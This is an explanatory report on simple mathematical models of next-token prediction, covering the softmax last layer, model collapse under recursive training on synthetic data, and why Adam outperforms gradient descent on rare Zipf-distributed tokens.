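# Simple models of next-token prediction and what they show about language models

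## Next-token prediction as a classification problem, and why researchers simplify it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train them on huge collections of text, adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody can work out on paper how all those weights change during training, so some theoretical researchers study much smaller models of the same task, small enough that a person can write down what they will learn. Most of these models keep the last step of a language model, which is a simple classifier, and replace or freeze everything before it.

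### One token at a time

The probability of a whole text splits into next-token steps. For a text of t tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₜ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of starting with "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". The tokens before the predicted one are its context. This factorization follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about language, so a model that gives the correct probabilities at every step also gives the correct probability for the whole text. To write text, the program draws one token, appends it to the context and repeats.

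Researchers make the assumptions when they choose how to supply the probabilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took them from tables of how often each letter follows the one before it, then the two before it, and then did the same for words. Researchers now call these n-gram models, and the one that looks only at the current token is the bigram model. Shannon's sample from a table of word pairs begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which reads surprisingly well given that each word depends only on the one before it.

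A table of contexts quickly becomes too large as the contexts get longer. A vocabulary of V tokens has Vⁿ possible contexts of length n. With V = 49,152, which is fairly small by current standards, there are 2.4 billion possible two-token contexts, many of which never occur in any training text. A neural network replaces the table with a function that can compute a prediction for any context, including those absent from its training text.

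### The last layer is a linear classifier

In current models that function is a transformer, a network design in which each token's representation draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Its product, for each context, is a list of d numbers, the context vector h. From there to the probabilities is a short way. A weight matrix W, with one row wₖ for each token in the vocabulary, turns the context vector into V raw scores called logits:

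z = Wh, that is, zₖ = wₖ · h

The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, so that they become positive numbers adding up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

These two lines make up a linear softmax classifier. Statisticians know it as multi-class logistic regression, the name that Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, also give to the last layer of a language model. The classes are the tokens. Designs for the rest of the network vary a good deal, but as Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out, the ones in use share this ending. It is no small part of the machine either. In the largest of their own test models, with V = 49,152 and d = 4,096, W holds about 200 million weights, a tenth of the total. (That d is so much smaller than V restricts which sets of probabilities the layer can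 express.)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to every logit cancels. Each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities: z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b). Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero as long as the logits are finite, because an exponential is never zero.

Language models are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad their predictions are. It is the average over the training text of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 (natural logarithms throughout), and one predicted with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in which the average loss falls fastest and moves the weights a small step that way.

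That direction has a simple formula. Take a single prediction, and let yₖ be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The loss is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − Σₖ yₖ zₖ

Differentiate with respect to one logit zₖ. The first term gives exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which is pₖ again, and the second gives yₖ. So the derivative is pₖ − yₖ. Each logit is wₖ · h, so the chain rule multiplies this by the context vector:

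gradient for wₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) h

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's row of W is the token's predicted probability minus 1 if the token came next, or minus 0 if it didn't, times the context vector h. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the row towards h if the model gave the token too little probability, and away from h if it gave the token too much.

A training text can contain the same context many times with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, therefore sorts the text by distinct context. Write fⱼ for the share of training examples that have context j, and q(k | j) for the fraction of those in which token k came next. Averaging the gradient over the whole text gives

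gradient for wₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ (p(k | j) − q(k | j)) hⱼ

For each context, the loss equals the entropy of the observed next-token frequencies, which no model can change, plus the KL divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.

### With one-hot contexts, training amounts to counting

Suppose now that each context has its own reserved place in the context vector, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Such a one-hot context picks out a single column of W, so the logit of token k after context j is simply the entry Wₖⱼ, and no other context touches it. The sum in the gradient formula shrinks to one term:

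gradient for Wₖⱼ = fⱼ (p(k | j) − q(k | j))

The gradient is zero at the best fit, and fⱼ is positive for every context that occurs, so p(k | j) = q(k | j). This means the learned probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* by setting the gradient to zero.

The argument has a gap where a token never followed the context, because softmax cannot produce the required zero. The KL divergence closes it. For any x > 0, log x ≤ x − 1, so summing over the tokens that did occur,

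−KL = Σₖ q(k | j) log [p(k | j) / q(k | j)] ≤ Σₖ [p(k | j) − q(k | j)] ≤ 0

with equality only when p and q agree. No prediction can therefore beat the observed frequencies, and a model can come as close to them as it likes by pushing the logits of unseen tokens far enough down.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and a context occurs 10 times, followed 6 times by A, 3 times by B and once by C. The best-fitting probabilities for A, B and C are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's logit is log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than B's and log 6 ≈ 1.79 higher than C's. The absolute values of the logits are arbitrary, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

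If gradient descent starts with all logits at zero, each token has probability 0.2 and the loss on this context is log 5 ≈ 1.61. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency, which is −0.4 for A, −0.1 for B, +0.1 for C and +0.2 each for D and E. One step of size 1 changes the logits to 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.290, 0.215, 0.176, 0.159 and 0.159. This lowers the loss to 1.38. Further steps bring it closer to its minimum of 0.90, the entropy of the three observed frequencies.

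The logits of D and E keep falling toward minus infinity. Each token's observed frequency is zero, so the gradient on its logit equals its predicted probability, which is always positive. The logits fall more and more slowly because the gradient shrinks with the probability. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps cuts the two tokens' probabilities to about a tenth and widens the gap between their logits and those of the other tokens by only log 10 ≈ 2.3. As Thrampoulidis notes, the loss stays above its floor for any finite weights.

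D and E may be missing from the sample only by chance. A token with a true probability of 5 per cent fails to appear in ten draws about 60 per cent of the time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) attributes the zeros in such frequency tables partly to limited sampling and partly to language itself, since many tokens cannot follow a given context. Builders of n-gram models used to reserve a little probability for unseen words. Plain cross-entropy does not, so the one-hot model reproduces chance features of its sample as well as real patterns in the language.

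### Three versions of the linear model

One-hot contexts are the most drastic simplification. They keep the softmax, the loss and the randomness of a finite sample, but discard every relation between contexts. "The cat sat on the" and "a cat sat on the" are as different as any other two contexts, and a context missing from the training text keeps its initial logits. Seddik and colleagues accept this to make the analysis tractable. They separate error caused by too little data from error caused by too weak a model, and the one-hot version removes the second. To bring it back, they suggest replacing the one-hot vectors with random vectors of limited dimension.

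This model is hard to take literally because, as Zucchet and colleagues observe, any context longer than a few tokens occurs at most a handful of times in natural text. A table of full contexts would mostly record single events and give probability 1 to whatever came next. It makes more sense to think of a one-hot context as a short one, or as a group of texts that the network treats alike.

Fixed context vectors restore some of the overlap. Each context i gets a vector hᵢ of d numbers that stays fixed while gradient descent trains W. A step of size η on context i also changes the logits of context j, by −η (hᵢ · hⱼ)(pᵢ − qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the lists of predicted and observed probabilities for context i. Training on one context can therefore improve or worsen the predictions for contexts with similar vectors. If two contexts have identical vectors, the model gives them the same prediction,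 and the best it can do is pool their counts. At the best fit, the errors no longer have to be zero for every context, as long as their contributions to the gradient cancel when summed over contexts. Thrampoulidis shows that the errors can still all vanish if the vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Real language models don't meet this condition because they have vastly more contexts than dimensions.

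This version leaves out how the model computes the context vectors. Thrampoulidis takes them as given, and Zucchet and colleagues mostly draw them at random from a sphere. Zucchet and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the last layer is the only part that connects to the vocabulary and that it shapes every training signal passing back into the rest of the network. They call the learning of context vectors "an important but secondary concern", which is debatable, since nearly all of a language model's weights are used to compute those vectors. But they also test their predictions on whole transformers.

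The context vectors can also be made trainable, so that gradient descent adjusts W and all the hⱼ together. This assumes that the network could map any context to any vector. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to study how training arranges contexts relative to one another, which the frozen model cannot show because its context vectors are fixed. But the model leaves out the architecture that computes a vector from a context's tokens, so it cannot show which arrangements a transformer could easily learn or how it would handle a new text.

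To check the simple model, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-layer transformer on a simplified set of children's stories, with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until its loss was within roughly 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The angles between its context vectors formed much the same pattern as those in the simple model trained on the same data. This is encouraging, but the transformer had 128 dimensions for 104 tokens, whereas language models usually have fewer dimensions than tokens, and few are trained until their loss is close to the minimum.

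### What the simplification buys

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of neural networks is hard to develop because too many quantities depend on one another, even though researchers can record every weight and gradient. It proposes studying simple models, as physicists do when they use a mass on a spring or a single hydrogen atom to build intuition for far more complicated systems.

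For next-token prediction, the most useful gain from simplifying the model is a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl. The term log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) is a convex function of the logits, the other term is linear, and the logits are linear in W when the context vectors are fixed. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss, so a theorem about the lowest loss also describes where training leads. Making the context vectors freely trainable destroys convexity. Flipping the sign of W and of every context vector leaves the logits unchanged, so the two solutions fit equally well. Halfway between them, all weights are zero and every token is equally likely. This midpoint fits worse than either solution, which is impossible if the loss is convex.

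Simple models also yield formulas. In the one-hot case, a training run reduces to a table of counts, so a theorist can use the known statistics of counts instead of running the training. Sometimes a formula also describes the whole course of training. Zucchet and colleagues consider a context whose possible next tokens are all equally likely. The logits of the possible tokens then rise together and those of the impossible tokens fall together, so V coupled equations reduce to one equation for the gap between the two groups.

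Researchers also simplify the problem because natural text shows which token came next but not the probabilities behind it. Zucchet and colleagues counted three-word sequences in a collection of children's stories and generated 100 million tokens of new text from those counts, so they knew the true distribution of the next word after every pair of words. For real text, where they didn't know the true distribution, they compared a language model with one billion weights to one with 13 billion. They acknowledge that the larger model's predictions are also far from the true distribution.

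Small models also make it easier to change one thing at a time. Zucchet and colleagues separately varied the size of the transformer, the dimension of its context vectors and the length of training on their generated text. In an ordinary language model, such factors change together, so a larger d also means a larger network. To isolate the effect of d at the last layer, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion weights with identical transformers and narrowed only the final step, using from 32 to 4,096 dimensions.

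Simon and colleagues describe the drawbacks of these simplifications for models that are linear in their weights, as the first two versions here are. Such models do not learn features, meaning they never change their own representation of the input, and they often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also leave out the non-convex part of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, stays close to the linear regime, so conclusions about fine-tuning may carry over better than conclusions about training from scratch.

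The simplified data also lack the structure of natural language, which Zucchet and colleagues say their analysis sets aside. They assume that a network learns a context at a rate proportional to how often it appears, but a real network can predict the next token well in a rare context because that context resembles a common one.

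## Training each model on the previous model's output

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier language models. This raises the worry that models deteriorate when they learn from other models' output, which Shumailov and colleagues named "model collapse" in 2023. Seddik and colleagues use one-hot contexts to work out what happens when this training is repeated for many rounds. In the one-hot model, the learned probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so each round amounts to drawing a sample of tokens and counting them.

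The simplest version, and the worst case, is fully synthetic training. For a given context, the first model's probabilities are the token frequencies in a sample of n next tokens from the true distribution. The second model's probabilities are the frequencies in a sample of n tokens from the first model, and so on. Seddik and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a real model this way, but this case can be solved exactly.

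### How fast the distribution narrows

The sum of the squared probabilities, S = Σᵢ pᵢ², is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the model are the same. It measures how narrow the distribution is, and equals 1/k when k tokens are equally likely and 1 when a single token has all the probability. S₀ is its value in the true distribution, and Sₘ is its expected value in the m-th model.

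If the current model gives token i probability pᵢ, the number of times Xᵢ that it turns up in the next sample follows a binomial distribution, with mean npᵢ and variance npᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The expected square of Xᵢ is the variance plus the squared mean. Dividing by n² gives the expected square of the token's new probability:

E[(Xᵢ/n)²] = pᵢ/n + (1 − 1/n) pᵢ²

Summing over all tokens turns this into a rule for S:

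Sₘ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) Sₘ₋₁

The rule also has a direct explanation. Draw two tokens from the new model, which means picking twice from its n training samples. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same sample and match automatically. Otherwise they land on two separate draws from the old model, which match with probability Sₘ₋₁. Subtracting both sides from 1 shows that 1 − S shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n in every generation, so

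Sₘ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ (1 − S₀)

Suppose n = 100, there are 52 possible tokens, and S₀ = 0.1, the value for ten equally likely tokens. After 100 generations, S rises to about 0.67, which means the distribution is narrower than that of a fair coin toss. The remaining diversity, 1 − S, halves about every 69 generations.

### Why one token takes over, and which one

A token missing from one sample gets probability zero in the next model, so no later sample can contain it. In every generation there is also some chance that all n draws give the same token. Over enough generations this is bound to happen, and every later model then produces only that token. Seddik and colleagues call this total collapse.

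Rare tokens usually disappear first. A token with probability p is missing from a sample of n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so with n = 100, a token of probability 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in a single generation. But the expected frequency of any token i in the next sample equals its current probability, so its expected probability stays at its true value pᵢ in every generation. Its probability eventually becomes either 0 or 1, and the expected value is then the chance that it is 1. Token i therefore has probability pᵢ of ending up as the only token left. On average, this happens to the 1 per cent token in one run out of a hundred, and it disappears in the other 99.

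Averaged over many runs, the models are exactly right in every generation, but each run ends with only one token left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by the single run, because nobody trains a series of large models many times and averages the results. The one-hot model illustrates the difference between the average and a single run well.

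Seddik and colleagues also bound the average time to total collapse, T. Before collapse, at least one of the n samples differs from the rest, which limits how close S can be to 1. In the other direction, S can't fall below 1/k if only k tokens are possible. Combining these limits with the formula for Sₘ gives

1 + (1 − S₀)(n − 1)/(1 − 1/k) ≤ E[T] ≤ 1 + (1 − S₀) n(n − 1)

In the example, the mean collapse time is between about 92 and 8,900 generations. The upper bound is high because it allows for a distribution that stays one sample short of collapse for a very long time. In simulations with n between 10 and 400, Seddik and colleagues found that the collapse time grew roughly in proportion to n, near the lower bound, and suspected that the n² in the upper bound was unnecessary.

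### The same process in genetics

Population geneticists had already solved this problem using the Wright–Fisher model, which Blythe and McKane date to the 1930s in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*. In this model, a population has a fixed number of genes. Each gene in a new generation is copied from one picked at random from the previous generation, and the same gene can be copied several times. Variants of the gene, called alleles, become more or less common purely by chance, a process called genetic drift. Fully synthetic training is the same process, with the n sampled tokens as genes and the vocabulary entries as alleles. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) drew the comparison for language models, and Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the two processes are identical for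 a model that ignores context.

The genetic literature has a formula for the average time until one allele is left. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, give it for any number of alleles, using an approximation that is accurate for large populations. In the notation here it is

E[T] ≈ −2n Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)

When no token dominates at the start, the right-hand side is close to n(2 − S₀). In the example, this is about 190 generations, roughly twice the lower bound and a small fraction of the upper bound. The right-hand side never exceeds 2n, however many tokens there are, which confirms that the collapse time grows in proportion to n.

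The ceiling of 2n comes from tracing the samples backwards. Each of the n tokens in a late sample is a copy of a token in the sample before, and so on back. Any two separate lines of descent meet with probability 1/n at each generation back. With j lines there are j(j − 1)/2 pairs, so the wait for the next meeting is about 2n/(j(j − 1)) generations. Adding up these waits from j = n down to j = 2 gives 2n(1 − 1/n). Once only one line is left, every token in the late sample is a copy of the same ancestor, so all the tokens are the same. Most lines die out early. With n = 100, a sample ten generations later descends from about 16 of the original 100 tokens on average, so at most about 16 of the 52 distinct tokens remain.

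Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate the collapse time of the same process differently, as proportional to the number of samples, n, times the entropy of the starting distribution. They conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before anyone noticed. Their formula is right for two distinct tokens but too high for many, because entropy keeps rising with the number of distinct tokens while the true time stays below 2n. Correcting the formula does not affect their conclusion much, because 2n is still enormous when n is a quadrillion.

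The choice of n is the weaker point, because Schaeffer and colleagues treat all text as one big sample, whereas in the one-hot model each context has its own n. A context that occurs ten times would collapse in about 19 generations, no matter how much other text there is. So the simple model predicts fast collapse in rare contexts, which include most long ones, and almost none in common contexts.

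### Keeping some real data

Seddik and colleagues then train each later model on the original N real tokens plus n new ones generated by the previous model. This prevents total collapse, because every token in the real sample always keeps some probability. The remaining concern is how far later models drift from the first, which learned only from the real sample.

They measure this by adding up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. They prove an upper limit on the expected distance that holds for every generation but grows exponentially with n. From this they conclude that there should be exponentially less synthetic data than real data for the models to stay close to the first.

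The bound is extremely loose, though the result would be alarming if it were tight. In one of the paper's simulations, N = 100, n = 10 and the vocabulary has 600 tokens. The bound is then about 25,000, for a distance that cannot exceed 2. It is this loose because the proof uses an upper limit on the probability of a large deviation. For small deviations this limit is far above 1, and the proof adds up these values without capping them at 1.

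A direct calculation gives a very different picture. It is this report's own and does not come from the paper. Let α = n/(N + n) be the synthetic share of the training data, p⁽ᵐ⁾ the m-th model's probabilities, and r⁽ᵐ⁾ the frequencies in the n tokens drawn from it. The next model is a weighted average of the real and synthetic frequencies:

p⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) p⁽¹⁾ + α r⁽ᵐ⁾

and therefore

p⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ − p⁽¹⁾ = α (r⁽ᵐ⁾ − p⁽¹⁾)

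The distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the new model is at most 2α from the first, where α is the synthetic share of the training data. If that share is 5 per cent, the distance never exceeds 0.1, however many generations are trained. This takes 19 real samples for each synthetic one, a ratio that stays fixed instead of growing exponentially.

Following the variance gives a sharper result. The synthetic frequencies r⁽ᵐ⁾ equal p⁽ᵐ⁾ plus sampling noise. The noise is zero on average, and its expected square, summed over tokens, is (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)/n, which is at most 1/n. Let Dₘ be the expected squared deviation of the m-th model from the first, also summed over tokens. The noise is uncorrelated with the deviation so far, so the squares add:

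Dₘ₊₁ ≤ α² (Dₘ + 1/n), with D₁ = 0

Repeating this step brings the right-hand side up to a fixed point and never beyond it:

Dₘ ≤ α² / (n(1 − α²)) = n / (N(N + 2n)) < 1/(2N)

The last expression does not contain n, so the squared deviation stays below 1/(2N) even if synthetic tokens outnumber real ones by a million to one. At that ratio, each new sample adds almost no noise, so even the weak pull of the real data is enough to limit the deviation. For N = 100 and n = 10, the limit is 0.0008. With 52 possible tokens, this keeps the expected distance below about 0.21, compared with the 25,000 in the paper.

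The first model is estimated from N real samples, and its expected squared error is (1 − S₀)/N. Keeping the factor 1 − S₀ in the calculation shows that the loop adds at most half that much error. Seddik and colleagues' exact formula for Sₘ in this setting gives the same answer, since Sₘ − S₁ equals Dₘ. They also remark that S stays near S₀ for large N when synthetic data vastly outnumber real data, which is hard to reconcile with their advice. But squared error gives little weight to rare tokens. The probability of a token that occurs once in the real data can fall as low as 1/(N + n) for a while, although it can always recover.

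Seddik and colleagues also tested both settings on an eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2. They trained it on a small collection of Shakespeare's texts, using a vocabulary of 65 characters as tokens. They then treated this model's distribution as the true one and trained later generations on its output. Because the later models had the same design, they could represent the true distribution almost exactly, which left sampling as the main source of error. Over 300 contexts, the average distance from the first-generation model kept growing when each model was trained only on the previous model's output, but stayed stable when data from the original model was mixed in. The validation loss also showed overfitting in the fully synthetic case. These results agree with the direction of the theory's predictions, but the experiment does not test the formulas for the speed of collapse.

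### If old data stay in the pool

Model output is added to the web's existing text rather than replacing it, so the next model can learn from both. Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether collapse still happens under these conditions.

Shumailov and colleagues raised the alarm about this kind of training with experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Shumailov's group fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before. Perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the loss, rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. Later models also wrote text that the original would never have produced. For a simpler model, the normal distribution, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected error grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer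 and colleagues point out that the error grows because the mean drifts further and further from its original value, rather than because the variance shrinks.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the loop with and without deleting the old data. They trained transformers with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens, and started each generation from a fresh network. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the test loss rose with each generation. When the output was added to the previous data, the loss stayed level or fell. When they increased the amount of data without keeping any old text, the models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so larger training sets alone do not explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

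Linear regression, with the same amount of fresh noise added in each generation, shows why keeping the old data limits the error. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the expected squared error after m generations is m times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise contributes 1/i² times the first model's error. The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

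The one-hot model behaves the same way, as applying the variance calculation above to a growing pool shows. If the pool gains n tokens per generation, 1 − S is multiplied by 1 − 1/(ni²) in generation i, instead of by 1 − 1/n. The product of these factors never reaches zero, and the squared error again stays below π²/6 times that of the first model. The table gives S for the earlier example, where the first model's S is 0.109.

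| Training data for each new model | S after 100 generations | S in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's 100 tokens | 0.671 | 1 |
| The latest model's 100 tokens and the 100 real ones | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| All tokens so far, real and synthetic | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| The latest model's tokens only, 100 more each generation | 0.146 | 1 |

The last row covers growing, purely synthetic data. In theory this model collapses, but it would take about 10³⁰ generations to lose half its diversity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' transformers deteriorated visibly within a few generations in the corresponding experiment, so either many contexts had few samples or sampling noise was not the only source of error.

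Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, the loss of all variety and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had gone up, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a runaway increase in error unlikely as long as real data remain in the training pool, but they do expect models to lose some rare material. (Two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are not independent judges.) *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds another definition, which compares a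 model's error with what the same amount of natural data would have given. This is a stricter standard than asking whether the error stays bounded.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, find that in regression as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This seems to contradict the accumulation results because it rests on different assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, explain that the synthetic data in that analysis come from a distribution that is wrong to begin with, and that there is no loop in which models train on earlier models' output. More data cannot average away a fixed error. The one-hot model has no such error, because its synthetic samples are right on average.

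Barzilai and Shamir study accumulating data for general statistical models that learn by maximising the probability of their training data, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the models stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. The number of samples per generation has to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. They also construct cases without the smoothness conditions in which the first model is excellent and the second fails badly with a fixed probability, although all the original data are still in the training set. They believe, but don't prove, that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately, and this seems plausible for softmax outputs.

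A middle case, in which the pool grows but each model learns from a sample of limited size, is probably closer to practice. Seddik and colleagues simulated this with only ten tokens per generation, each drawn from the real data or a randomly chosen earlier model. The distance from the first model soon levelled off, and only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single token within 500 generations. When the tokens came from a fixed number of recent models instead, collapse still happened but took longer than with one model. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), later work on limited samples from a growing pool shows a slow and gradual decline.

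Evidence from larger training runs covers only one round, which is too short to show drift. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing natural text with text that a model had rephrased did not make new models worse, which makes it hard to believe that any amount of synthetic text is harmful. Textbook-style synthetic text did raise the loss, especially with small amounts of data. By October 2026, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) described the field's position as conditional: recursion alone does not determine collapse, accumulation helps a great deal, and even accumulation requires regularity conditions.

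### Bias, shared contexts and filtering

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that fails to find the best fit. The one-hot model has only the first, which matters because sampling errors are random and partly cancel, whereas a systematic error can go in the same direction every time. Suppose each model gives some token a probability b higher than its share of the training data. With accumulation, the token's share of the pool then rises by b/2, b/3, b/4 and so on. These steps shrink, but their sum has no finite limit, so accumulation slows the drift but does not bound it.

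The one-hot model shares nothing between contexts, so rare tokens may survive longer in a neural network than the formulas imply. The model also takes the number of samples per context as given, but in a real loop the previous model generates the contexts too, and they can disappear. Riis shows this with a model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each, rare word pairs vanished, so the model fell back on shorter contexts, which made its text more generic.

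Finally, people and programs choose which output to publish and which to train on. Riis calls this selection, by analogy with genetics, and proves that it can preserve structure that drift would remove, provided that the filter selects for something the simple model cannot produce by itself. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one such system, which generates many candidate questions, keeps those that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a stronger labeller answer them before they join the training data. If the labeller is reliable, every round adds new information, unlike in the closed loop that Seddik and colleagues study. Filters can also reduce variety. When Riis filtered out continuations that would soon lead to unfamiliar word pairs, the Conan Doyle model could use its full two-word contexts for longer, but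 its text became more repetitive.

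## Rare words and the choice of optimiser

In the calculations on model collapse, every model fits its training sample perfectly, so a rare token disappears only by chance. Real training stops well before a perfect fit, and plain gradient descent fits common words long before rare ones. This matters because rare words together make up a large part of the text.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens follows the law exactly, the most common token makes up 9 per cent of the text, and the ten-thousandth appears about once in 110,000 tokens. The top 100 tokens cover 47 per cent of the text, but those ranked below the top 1,000 cover 32 per cent. In a vocabulary of V tokens, the k most common cover roughly log k / log V of the text.

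*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this law to explain a difference between optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Developers of language models have long used an optimiser called Adam because it lowers the loss much faster than gradient descent. On image recognition the two often perform about equally well, and it was unclear what makes language different.

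### Adam and sign descent

Gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size η. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one weight's gradients are a thousand times smaller than another's, Adam divides their average by a number that is also a thousand times smaller, so both weights move about equally far.

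When the averages cover only the current step, the ratio is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is +1 or −1. This gives sign descent, which moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, however small the gradient. Theorists use it in place of Adam because it doesn't use gradients from earlier steps. To check the substitution, Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer with each method and found that the two behaved similarly. Normalised gradient descent, which fixes the overall length of each step but keeps its direction, did less to close the gap between common and rare words.

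### Why gradient descent is slow on rare words

A toy problem without softmax shows the difficulty. Each word k has a frequency fₖ and a single weight, which is a distance eₖ from its best value. The loss is the average squared distance, weighted by frequency:

½ Σₖ fₖ eₖ²

The gradient for word k is fₖeₖ, so one step of gradient descent changes the error to

eₖ − η fₖ eₖ = (1 − η fₖ) eₖ

Gradient descent multiplies the error on word k by 1 − ηfₖ at each step. A larger step size η would speed up the rare words, but above 2/f₁ the error on the most common word grows with every step. With η = 1/f₁ and Zipf's law, the factor for the kth word is 1 − 1/k. The error on the tenth word then halves in about 7 steps, and the error on the ten-thousandth in about 6,900. Sign descent changes every error by η at each step, whatever the word's frequency, but it ends up jumping back and forth across the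 best value.

In the linear softmax classifier, the gradient also weights each context's error by how often the context occurs. For an exact result, Kunstner and colleagues take one-hot contexts and let each be followed by only one token, so that fₖ is the frequency of both context k and its token. All logits start at zero. The wrong tokens always share the same logit, by symmetry, so the loss depends only on the gap g between the right token's logit and theirs:

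ℓₖ = log(1 + (V − 1) e^(−g))

Their theorem compares continuous versions of the two methods, with infinitely small steps and with t for the number of steps times the step size. Under gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, the gap grows at a rate of about fₖ(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right token. Late in training, 1 − p is nearly equal to the loss, and both are proportional to e^(−g). Therefore

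dℓₖ/dt ≈ −fₖ ℓₖ², which gives ℓₖ ≈ 1/(fₖ t)

A word that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss.

Under sign descent, the right logit rises at speed 1 and the wrong ones fall at speed 1. The gap is 2t for every word, so

ℓₖ = log(1 + (V − 1) e^(−2t))

The loss now falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on frequency. (The paper prints the exponent as −Vt, but the logit equations in its proof give −2t, which does not change the conclusion.) Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because every context has its own coordinate, and that a single very large step of gradient descent would also solve it.

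### From Wikipedia to barcoded digits

For a realistic test, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small, a 12-layer transformer, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the roughly 50,000 tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data, and tracked the loss of each group. After 15,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random batch of text, the loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still higher than before training. Adam lowered the loss in all ten groups. The same pattern appeared on text not used in training.

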